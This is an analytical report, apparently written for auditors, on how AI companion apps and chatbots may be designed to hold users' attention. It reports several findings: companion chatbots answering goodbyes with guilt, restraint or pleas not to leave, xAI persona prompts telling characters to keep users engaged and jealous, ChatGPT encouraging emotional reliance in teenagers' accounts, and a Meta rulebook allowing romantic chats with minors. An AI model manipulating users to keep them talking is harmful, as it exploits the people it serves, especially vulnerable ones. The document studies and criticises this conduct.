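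Two of the researchers sorted the responses and agreed almost perfectly. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's responses, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The study's headline figure, 37.4%, is the average for these five apps. It excludes the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, in which they found none.

Three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults tested what such replies do. In the first, people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last, other participants each read one of these exchanges from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

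| Reply to a goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages people then sent, on average | Wish to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | None | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
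| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. A further 3% ignored the goodbye, which the experiments didn't test.)

The claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" comes from the second row. It is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The teaser produced about three more messages and kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16. Much of the engagement counted was people trying to leave. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were going, often politely. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

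In the second experiment, people who saw the teaser were more curious than those who saw a neutral farewell, but they didn't expect continuing to be more fun, so enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The effect didn't depend on a long relationship, since it was just as large after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

Restraint, neglect and pressure to answer made people significantly keener to quit, which supports the researchers' warning that these tactics may drive customers away. The teaser, by far the most effective tactic, did not. De Freitas later said in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. A company can apparently use the teaser without driving many customers away, at least among people who have seen it once.

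### Did anyone choose those goodbyes?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training the model for engagement, from developers' prompts, or from neither. They do take its absence in Flourish as support for the view that an app's purpose shapes its behavior. Flourish does show that a companion can let users leave without objecting. But it is a single wellness assistant, whereas on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A character that a user has written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when the person talking to him logs off.

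Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, although both apps offer a range of characters and carry advertisements. Some of this gap may come from the method. Chai and Flourish were the only apps whose APIs the researchers used to start conversations automatically, and chatbots can behave differently through an API.

The mix of tactics gives a better clue. Teasers work best whether a company counts minutes, messages or customers kept, but they made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. Pleas not to be abandoned made up 21%, even though they held people least and annoyed them badly. A company that had tested different replies to goodbyes on its users would have learned quickly that teasers work best, and its app would mostly use them. The actual mix looks more like models imitating clingy characters from fiction than like the result of careful tuning. This argument is weakened by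 the fact that the participants had only just met Jessie, since guilt may work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

So the study is good evidence that these apps pressure people to stay, but fairly weak evidence that their developers intended it. According to WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, Replika said that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks, Character.AI said it hadn't reviewed the study, and the other three companies didn't respond to requests for comment. All five could have learned of the problem since 2025, and it is easy to test how an app responds to a goodbye, so finding the same rates today would strengthen the case that the pressure is intentional.

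A companion app called Cute AI needs less interpretation. When a user tries to leave, it displays a plea to stay and two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's article on the Center for Democracy & Technology's dark patterns study. Staying and leaving each take one tap, so counting steps would miss the asymmetry, which is all in the wording. Unlike a chat reply, a button label is normally fixed text.

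The label "Still leave cruelly" is far stronger evidence about its developer than a generated plea would be. It reads like a clumsy translation, and the original may be more playful, which an auditor could check by switching the app to its developer's language. But it is hard to see how translation would have turned a neutral word for "leave" into an accusation of cruelty.

### Friction that protects the user

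Companies also add friction to protect users, through features such as break reminders, age checks and crisis messages, and they cite these features when critics accuse them of chasing engagement. Such a feature deserves credit only if it has a real chance of working. To help judge this, an auditor can check whether users can dismiss it with one tap, whether the company measured its effect, and whether it appears where the company says the danger is.

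ChatGPT's break reminder, with its buttons for "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", is well placed. It appears during long sessions, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. But one tap dismisses the reminder, and it only partly addresses the problem OpenAI described, which is that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A user who takes a walk and then resumes the same chat returns to a conversation of the same length. The break may help the user, but suggesting a new chat would address the model's fault more directly.

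OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by showing it to a random half of the people in long sessions and comparing when the two groups stop and how soon they return. Counting taps on "This was helpful" wouldn't be enough, since people may press it just to close the box. A company that tests the wording of its subscription offers but never checks whether its break reminder leads to breaks probably doesn't care much whether the reminder works.

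Users can't click past Character.AI's restrictions on minors as they can a reminder. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced a limit of two hours a day, to be lowered in stages, for the weeks before its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s took effect. Minors can still evade the restrictions by giving a false age, so the restrictions are only as good as the age checks the company introduced with them. An auditor should find out how many accounts the checks moved into the under-18 group and how many adults they blocked by mistake. The ban presumably reduced use of Character.AI a lot, which makes it a more convincing signal than a reminder, though the company was under regulatory pressure at the time and might not have introduced the ban otherwise.

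Crisis messages most often fail by not appearing where they are needed. A reporter for KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, role-played with a Character.AI companion and told it that she had swallowed all the pills it gave her, smoked cannabis and was about to go out with her keys. The character expressed shock and refused to let her drive, which is a decent response. But the app displayed links to mental health resources only when she typed explicitly that she wanted to kill herself. This was a single informal test, but it suggests that particular phrases trigger the links, and people in danger don't always use those phrases.

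Lawmakers can put friction in the wrong place too. According to Karpas, nearly every US state has seen bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, and most rely on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a co-author of the dark patterns study, objects that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding emotionally. If she is right, the reminders will interrupt people without changing much. Where the law requires reminders, they also can't be used as evidence of a company's priorities.

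### When a safeguard is missing

A missing safeguard is weaker evidence of a company's intent than an obstacle, because someone has to design an obstacle, while a safeguard can be missing without anyone having decided to leave it out. A company that has no break reminders may not have thought of them, may have had more urgent work, or may have expected people to dismiss them, so their absence doesn't show that the company wants people to stay up all night.

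The odds calculation gives the same answer. Suppose 90% of companies that put retention first have no break reminder, and 80% of other companies have none either. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so a missing reminder barely raises the odds that a company puts retention first. The ratio for the scripted guilt message in the earlier example was 15. The US Supreme Court was similarly reluctant to infer intent from missing safeguards alone in its 2005 *Grokster* decision on file-sharing software.

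A missing safeguard is stronger evidence of a company's priorities if someone there has considered it. An employee may have proposed it and been refused, or the company may already offer it to teenagers or business customers. The clearest case is a safeguard that the company built, tested and then removed. Before September 2020, Amazon's checkout had no plain "No thanks" button, and a shopper could have attributed that to a cluttered page. After that December, the button was missing again because executives had seen how it affected subscriptions and removed it.

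## Human-like features: voice, warmth, memory and persona

Some of a chatbot's human-like features, such as a drawn face, exist only because somebody built them, as with Amazon's cancellation pages. Warmth and talk of feelings can emerge from training without a designer choosing them, because models learn from text in which people constantly say "I" and describe their emotions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that people may treat an AI system as a person "by design or by pareidolic accident". Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in things like clouds. An auditor can sort the features by how much deliberate design each one requires.

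| Feature | How it gets into the product | What it shows about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "I", sympathy, claims of feeling | Training alone can produce it | Very little, unless the company knew and could have removed it |
| A consistently warm tone | Training, or a line in the system prompt | Little, until someone finds the line |
| A name, face or voice | Designers choose it | The company wanted a human-like product, for any of several reasons |
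| Memory of past chats | Engineers build it | Little, because it helps the user and the company alike |
| A pause that imitates typing | Engineers add it, and users wait longer | The company wanted human-likeness enough to slow the product down |
| A score that rises with time spent talking | Designers decide what earns points | The company rewards time spent |
| An instruction to keep the user attached | Someone writes it | Someone at the company wanted attachment |

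### Measuring human-likeness

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 human-like behaviors in models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Another model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each model. The opening messages invited human-like answers, for example by asking what the chatbot enjoyed as a child. Three other models then labeled the replies.

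The four profiles were similar. Relationship-building, such as empathy and validation, was the most frequent kind of behavior, followed by use of "I" and "me". Human-like behavior was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Most of the behaviors usually first appeared after the opening reply.

If four rivals ship nearly the same behavior, a shared cause is more likely than four matching decisions. The cause could be similar training data and human raters, or it could be the same commercial pressure, and this test can't separate the two. The models date from 2024, but later ones are probably warmer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior on a ten-point scale. The scores rose by almost a point a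 year.

Training on human text can't explain that rise by itself, because all of those models learned from it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers train on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. A developer following such ratings could release a warmer model each year without anyone deciding to make it warmer. Using those ratings is still a design choice, and a developer that learns they overstate the lasting appeal of warmth could give them less weight.

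*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with eight chatbot designs that combined a human or machine photo, a human or machine name, and human-like or machine-like writing. Writing style had the largest effect on how human a chatbot seemed. A design with a human name and photo but machine-like writing scored no higher than one that was machine-like throughout. The effects were small, with the design explaining less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. They still pose a problem for an auditor, because the developer may not have chosen the writing style at all. Names and faces are easy to trace to a decision but seem to contribute little.

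### The retention argument

Critics often say that companies make chatbots human-like to keep people using them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Human-likeness causes attachment.
2. Attached people use the product more.
3. The company profits when they do.
4. The company knows all this.

The first premise has good experimental support. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people who talked with the warm versions felt 10 points more connected and understood than people who talked with the cold ones, and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

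Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest. The typical model released in 2025 falls between the unadjusted version and that peak. People also liked the moderately warm version best, so a developer would have aimed for the same level of warmth whether it was tuning for attachment or only trying to please its users.

Liking and attachment diverged over time. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the month, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person joins this group.

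Some participants had a chatbot that could read their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed, but surprisingly, it made almost no difference to their attachment. People even thought that the warm versions without memory were personalizing their replies. If memory makes a chatbot harder to leave, attachment is probably not the main reason.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. People who had used the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. But Kirk and colleagues set the schedule, so they couldn't observe whether attached people would have chosen to talk for longer.

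### What a voice changed

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, did measure time spent. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups in all.

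| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness compared with text (scale of 1 to 4) | | 0.04 lower | 0.03 lower |
| Emotional dependence compared with text (scale of 1 to 5) | | 0.07 lower | 0.11 lower |

(The last two rows adjust for time spent and for each person's score at the start.)

People with a voice version used ChatGPT for longer, perhaps partly because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it. The 36-second difference in use between the two voices is harder to explain that way. People used the engaging voice most, yet it was associated with the lowest dependence. At least in this study, a human-like feature could raise use without raising attachment, which is a problem for an argument that infers one from the other.

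The differences in loneliness and dependence were tiny and disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less with other people than heavy users of text did. Text also drew out more emotional conversation and personal disclosure than either voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may imagine whatever personality they like behind written words, and that typing is more private than speaking.

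The study's better-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it, and less sociable. This doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who arrived lonely, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. A study could test for a causal effect by assigning some people to ten minutes a day and others to forty.

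The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks, but holidays or the time of year could account for that.

The favorable figures for voice have a similar weakness. They are adjusted for time spent, so they compare voice users with text users who talked for equally long, even though voice itself lengthened conversations. Text users who spent ten minutes a day with ChatGPT may have been unusually keen, while voice users who spent as long may just have been listening. The safest conclusion is that people spent more time with the voices and that no large harm from them appeared over four weeks of fairly light use.

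### Profit and knowledge

The third premise is strongest where a plan includes advertisements or limits free messages. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes seven ways in which chatbots exploit people's urge to look after relationships, and pairs each with a way of making money from it. One user said that arguments with a companion quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". Some of the other pairings are things a company *could* do, such as charging for a companion's secrets, so they show only a motive that nearly every company has.

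The same paper describes a case of attachment that probably nobody at Anthropic planned. A woman asked Claude to write an essay, and it added an acknowledgments section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love, raised it with Claude, and began a relationship with it.

Large developers can't plausibly say they never thought about human-like design. Four of Fang's co-authors worked at OpenAI, so people at the company have known since at least March 2025 that users spend more time with an expressive voice and that the voice looked fairly harmless. They published both results. Google's researchers have also run experiments on human-like design.

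Even if all four premises are true of a company, it doesn't follow that the company made its chatbot human-like *in order to* keep people using it. It may have wanted a pleasant voice for other reasons and been happy to find that people stayed longer. The argument needs a fifth premise about why the company made that choice, and documents can provide evidence for it where experiments on users can't.

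### xAI's companions

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman. Euronews (2025) reported that Ani had an "affection system", in which a user's choices influenced whether she blushed or sent a heart, but its source was Grok, and chatbots are unreliable about their own products. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is better evidence because testers used the app. They found that talking to a companion for longer, or doing things it "likes", raised the relationship level, and that keeping up a streak unlocked clothing for the character. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones. xAI charged for full access.

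Grok's website also exposed the companions' instructions, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The prompt for a conspiracy theorist character included "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." The Washington Post then obtained and verified the site's source code. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI had instructed Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It told another companion to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now", and a third to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

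These lines differ in strength as evidence. Jealousy can be characterization, since plenty of fiction has a jealous girlfriend and people who choose Ani may enjoy one. "Keep the human engaged" might only mean "don't be boring". Leaving someone "wanting more" describes how the user feels after the scene, and a company interested in retention would want users to feel that way.

The odds calculation shows that an instruction to leave users wanting more is much stronger evidence that a company puts retention first than a warm tone is. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% probability that a company puts retention first. If 95% of retention-first companies have a warm chatbot, and so do 90% of other companies, finding a warm chatbot raises the probability to 21%. If 30% of retention-first companies would write the instruction, compared with 1% of the others, finding it raises the probability from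 20% to 88%. These percentages are invented, but almost any plausible ones would give the instruction much more weight.

The affection system, levels and outfits add less evidence of what the developer is optimizing for, because they may all follow from a single decision to make a dating game, a genre that had such features long before chatbots. But someone still chose to award points for time spent talking, when a romance game could have rewarded something else, such as remembering a birthday.

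Two people told the Post that Musk had repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", to measure how long people talked to Grok. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment. If the two sources are right, the person with the most authority over Grok made time spent an optimization target for the whole product. The instructions alone could reflect one enthusiastic writer going too far, and the metric alone would not show that the companions had anything to do with that target, but together they make the retention argument about as strong as it can be without an internal memo about the launch.

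Fixed text in a product can show what a developer wants almost as directly as an instruction to the model. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a message that Character.AI displayed in 2025 to people who were deleting their accounts. It said they would lose, among other things, their chats and "the love that we shared". A company has good reason to warn people that their chats will disappear, but it doesn't need to mention love to do so.

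### The case for human-like design

Much of what makes a chatbot seem human also makes it easier to use. A voice helps people who can't see a screen, can't type, or are busy cooking. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes and said what had made it seem human or not. About a third mentioned how well the conversation flowed, and about a quarter mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. A company that worked only on making its chatbot quick and good at following a conversation would also make it seem more human.

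In the same study, 76% of people also said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. That demand is real, but it reflects a first impression, and Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of warmth fades with use. They also found that people rated warm and cold models as equally helpful. A developer can honestly say that users want warmth, but one that tracks its users for months should also know whether they still want it later.

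The evidence that companions relieve loneliness is mixed. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation slightly more than cold ones did, but the advantage shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Those participants came from the general public. Someone who is housebound and talks to nobody else may benefit more, but may also be more easily hurt. A company that offers companionship to such people isn't necessarily exploiting them, even if it needs them to come back.

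### Varying the persona

A developer has reason to make its chatbot warm whether it is optimizing for user demand, ease of use or retention, so an auditor learns more from differences in warmth between versions of a product than from the warmth itself.

Differences by user age are the easiest to check. Common Sense Media found that Grok app users who gave an age under 18 could choose only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Adults could also choose Ani or the foul-mouthed Bad Rudi. xAI could evidently ship a companion without romance, so including it for adults was a choice rather than a side effect of the model.

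The restriction worked badly. The website didn't ask for an age, and in long conversations Good Rudi began replying with explicit content in the adult companions' voices. xAI probably didn't want this, since it had built a separate version. Whether xAI neglected the risk or accepted it depends on whether it tested long conversations before the launch.

An auditor can learn more by checking which features a company removes for teenagers. If the company removes romance but keeps streaks, levels and notifications, it considers romance optional and return visits essential. If it removes all of them, caution or legal advice is the better explanation. An auditor could check OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers in the same way.

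Comparing countries can also separate explanations for a design choice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. They gave some chatbots a more human-like presentation, with a name, a human emoji, informal language and varying reply speeds. They made some more sociable, with more warmth and follow-up questions. The most human-like version led people to write more, but not to trust it more in a game played for real rewards. Human-likeness made people in Brazil more eager to use the chatbot again, while in Japan the human-like presentation without the extra sociability made them less eager.

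A company tuning for retention would therefore probably give its chatbot different personas in Brazil and Japan, while a company whose chatbot picked up its warmth from training would probably use much the same persona everywhere. These results are too rough to predict exactly what either company would do, because each version had only about 100 people in each country. A company that gives people what they like would also adapt to local taste, so differences between countries can suggest that warmth was deliberate but can't show why the company chose it.

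Comparing price plans could help show why a company gives its model a particular personality. Users in the same country probably like much the same personality whether their plan has advertisements or a flat fee, but the company has more reason to prolong conversations on the plan with advertisements. If the same model is noticeably clingier on that plan, user demand is a poor explanation. An auditor could test this by running the same few hundred conversations on an account of each type.

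## Comparing the design with policies and public statements

An auditor who found ChatGPT clingier on the plans with advertisements would next look up what OpenAI has said about this. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That wouldn't settle the matter, because the promise is about the company's targets and the auditor has seen only the product's behavior. Comparing a statement with a design takes four steps.

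1. Rewrite the statement as something a product could violate. "Ads are always labeled" passes easily, since one unlabeled ad would break it. If nothing an outsider could observe would count as a violation, the comparison stops here.
2. Date the statement and the feature.
3. Check that both cover the same product and the same users. A promise about ChatGPT's paid plans has no bearing on its free one.
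4. Decide whether the two agree, conflict, or don't meet because the statement is silent about the feature. Critics often report silence as conflict.

People often compare a company's statements with its products without checking the dates. In late 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. OpenAI was working on advertising by December 2, 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the work, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. The first ads appeared on February 9, 2026. Comparing Friar's statement with those ads shows that the plan changed, which she had said might happen, but not that she lied.

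### Which statements count for more

| Kind of statement | Example | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and specific | Amazon's settlement promise to let people cancel Prime by the method they used to join | A court can enforce it |
| Public and testable | OpenAI's promise to label every ad in ChatGPT | Anyone with an account can publish a screenshot, and a regulator may call the promise deceptive |
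| Aspirational | OpenAI's aim of helping its users "thrive" | Nothing, because nobody can prove the breach |

Wording matters as much as the type of document. A privacy policy is binding, but one that says the company "may" share data commits it to very little.

A company keeps a binding promise partly to stay out of court, so keeping it is weak evidence of goodwill. But if the company knowingly breaks one, whatever it gained must have mattered more to it than the legal risk.

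### OpenAI's August 2025 post

OpenAI's post about what it optimizes ChatGPT for mixes aspirations with testable claims. OpenAI wrote that it holds itself to one test, whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. An outsider could not demonstrate that a product fails this test. But OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help the person think it through. An auditor can ask a hundred versions of that question and count how often ChatGPT gives a verdict. OpenAI said only that this behavior was "rolling out soon", so an early failure would not have shown that it broke its commitment.

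Critics usually quote OpenAI's statements about attention, which commit it to less than they seem to. OpenAI wrote that it "cares more" about whether people finish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. A company could meet that standard while tracking minutes every day, as long as it cared slightly more about finished tasks. The January 2026 promise not to optimize for time spent is stricter. Neither statement rules out optimizing for return visits, which OpenAI said in its August post that it watches. The statements therefore wouldn't cover a feature that brought people back every morning, though a critic could fairly say that OpenAI should have promised more.

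Of the features that followed, the teasers of March 2026 came closest to conflicting with OpenAI's post, but OpenAI cut them so quickly that it at least acted as if the post applied.

Later testing of teenagers' accounts suggests that OpenAI may have removed too many of the questions that ended ChatGPT's replies. Common Sense Media's research arm ran the same mental health prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that, among replies to prompts that called for crisis help, the share ending in a question fell from 28% to 2%. A company trying to make chats longer would probably not have wanted that drop, but many of the missing questions were safety checks, such as whether a teenager who had been purging felt faint.

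ChatGPT still invited users to continue. It told a tester who was describing symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked for a rating on the App Store. This looks more like a neglected risk, in the terms used earlier, than an attempt to prolong a crisis. The company seems not to have checked how its usual design practices affect users in crisis.

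### Advertising in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's January 2026 principles make several claims that a product could violate: ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, ads are always separate and labeled, advertisers don't see conversations, and users will always have some way to avoid ads. By October, ChatGPT ads had reached 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

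OpenAI promised that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, but it never ruled out letting conversations influence the ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that does this by using a language model to interpret what someone wants over several turns of conversation, then running an auction for the ad space.

Ad placement has changed too. OpenAI said it would put ads at the bottom of answers "to start". In October 2026 it added a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, as shown in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). This isn't a broken promise either, because OpenAI had described only where ads would start.

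OpenAI says the ads are "visually separated" from the answers, which is partly a matter of taste. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog Pixel Envy, called them "barely-distinguished", with a grey background and the word "Sponsored". An auditor could settle this by showing screenshots to a few hundred people and asking them to point at the ad. A March 2026 update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* cites low dismissal rates, which are weaker evidence because people who don't recognize an ad won't dismiss it.

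In January, OpenAI planned to test ads on logged-in adults and promised to show none "in accounts where the user tells us or we predict" that the user is under 18. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reports that by May, American advertisers could also reach people who weren't logged in. The January promise doesn't cover a 15-year-old who hasn't logged in, because it applies only to accounts. OpenAI may protect these users in some other way, so an auditor should check before alleging anything.

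OpenAI now has a financial incentive that conflicts with its promise about time spent. Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Payment by views rewards OpenAI for longer visits. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate. The post's summary of OpenAI's ads principles covers labels, answers, privacy and user control but leaves out time spent. This isn't a retraction, since the post also says that the principles still guide the company, but it would be worth checking whether the next revision keeps the promise.

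OpenAI's central promise is easier to test because users on the Free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to the same post about the trial. An auditor can open twenty free accounts, opt half of them out, ask all of them the same few hundred shopping questions, and count how often the answers recommend current advertisers. This avoids comparing a free plan with a paid one, which may run a different model. If answers on the accounts with ads recommended advertisers more often, that would conflict with the promise. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that had learned during training to favor advertisers would do so on every account.

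Anthropic took the opposite position a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *Claude is a space to think* states that "Claude will remain ad-free", with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies, and no product placements that users didn't ask for. One screenshot of a sponsored link would prove a breach of that commitment. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from replies would give it a reason to optimize for time spent and return visits.

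So far the product matches the promise. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no mention of an ad tier or sponsored answers in the document Anthropic filed in October before listing its shares. This omission is stronger evidence than the same omission from a blog post would be, because a company that misleads investors about its business can face serious legal trouble. If Anthropic had firm plans to sell ads, it would probably have had to disclose them.

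Anthropic's promise not to show ads is stronger evidence of its plans than of its motives. Its revenue comes from subscriptions and usage fees, so giving up ads costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. The announcement also helped sell Claude against ChatGPT. Even without ads, Anthropic can profit from extra use, because some customers pay more when they use Claude more.

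Anthropic's promise to stay ad-free is also not permanent. The company wrote that if it needed to revisit the decision, it would be open about its reasons. It has changed its position on another issue before, when it stopped requiring users to opt in to training. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing power, and Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the share listing and these computing commitments could test its stance on ads. Staying ad-free would be much stronger evidence of its priorities in a bad year than in a good one, because it would need the advertising revenue more.

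### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Internal documents sometimes reveal more than a company's product or public statements. In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when building and training the company's chatbots, and it permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

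Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibit content that sexualizes children. It also said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

An outside tester could not have learned that people at Meta had considered letting chatbots flirt with minors and had written down that it was allowed. If a Meta chatbot had flirted with a test account registered to a 14-year-old, the tester would reasonably have suspected emergent behavior, since models learn romance from fiction. Meta's public policy would have supported that mistaken guess, because a chatbot that does something its company forbids has presumably malfunctioned.

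Internal rules are closer to design than to statements, since staff build the product according to them. They aren't promises to anyone, so they don't fit into the ranking of statements.

The document doesn't show that Meta wanted chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. It listed replies that were acceptable but, by its own description, not necessarily ideal or even preferable. It also doesn't connect the permission to engagement. The evidence best fits the finding that Meta tolerated this harm in pursuit of other goals, provided that the people who approved the document had read the passage. An approver can easily miss a line in 200 pages, but the rule came with sample replies, so whoever drafted it had thought about what it meant.

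### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's launch announcement for its teen version, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), is unusually easy to test because it names specific features. The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could rerun the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

| What OpenAI announced | What the testers found | Comparison |
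|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings | Replies were much the same as before the launch. When a tester's friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me" | Conflict |
| It blocks romantic or sexual roleplay | It refused direct requests, before and after the launch, but played along with lines such as "Are you cheating on me?" | Mostly agreement |
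| Parents can set Study Hours, when a tutoring mode is "on by default" | A teenager can leave the mode by deleting "@study" from a message | Agreement |
| Homework reminders redirect teenagers to the tutoring mode | Reminders appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT then did the homework in all 80, up from about 80% of runs before the launch | Agreement on paper |
| Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away | Two appeared in nearly 2,000 prompts | Agreement, barely |
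| Parents receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations" | None came from more than a dozen new accounts, after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Disputed |
| Users whom OpenAI estimates to be under 18 move to the teen version automatically | Adult accounts stayed adult for a week, though testers said they were 13 | Disputed |

The third row shows why the auditor should copy out the exact wording. Common Sense Media counted the easy exit from Study Hours as a failure. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios the exit was intentional, and that the company had chosen a flexible design over a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. A parent may well have expected a lock, but the product matched OpenAI's announcement, which described a default.

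On the alerts, OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which takes several hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, and it stood by its conclusion. The accounts linked for more than three hours matter most here, but the assessment doesn't say how many there were. Still, OpenAI added the delay to its help pages only after it saw a draft of the findings, so parents, like the institute, had no way of knowing about it before then.

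OpenAI has a better answer on age. The company says its system can take up to two weeks to make a prediction, and the institute's test lasted only seven days. The launch announcement didn't mention this delay, though, and a reader would take "automatically" to mean something faster.

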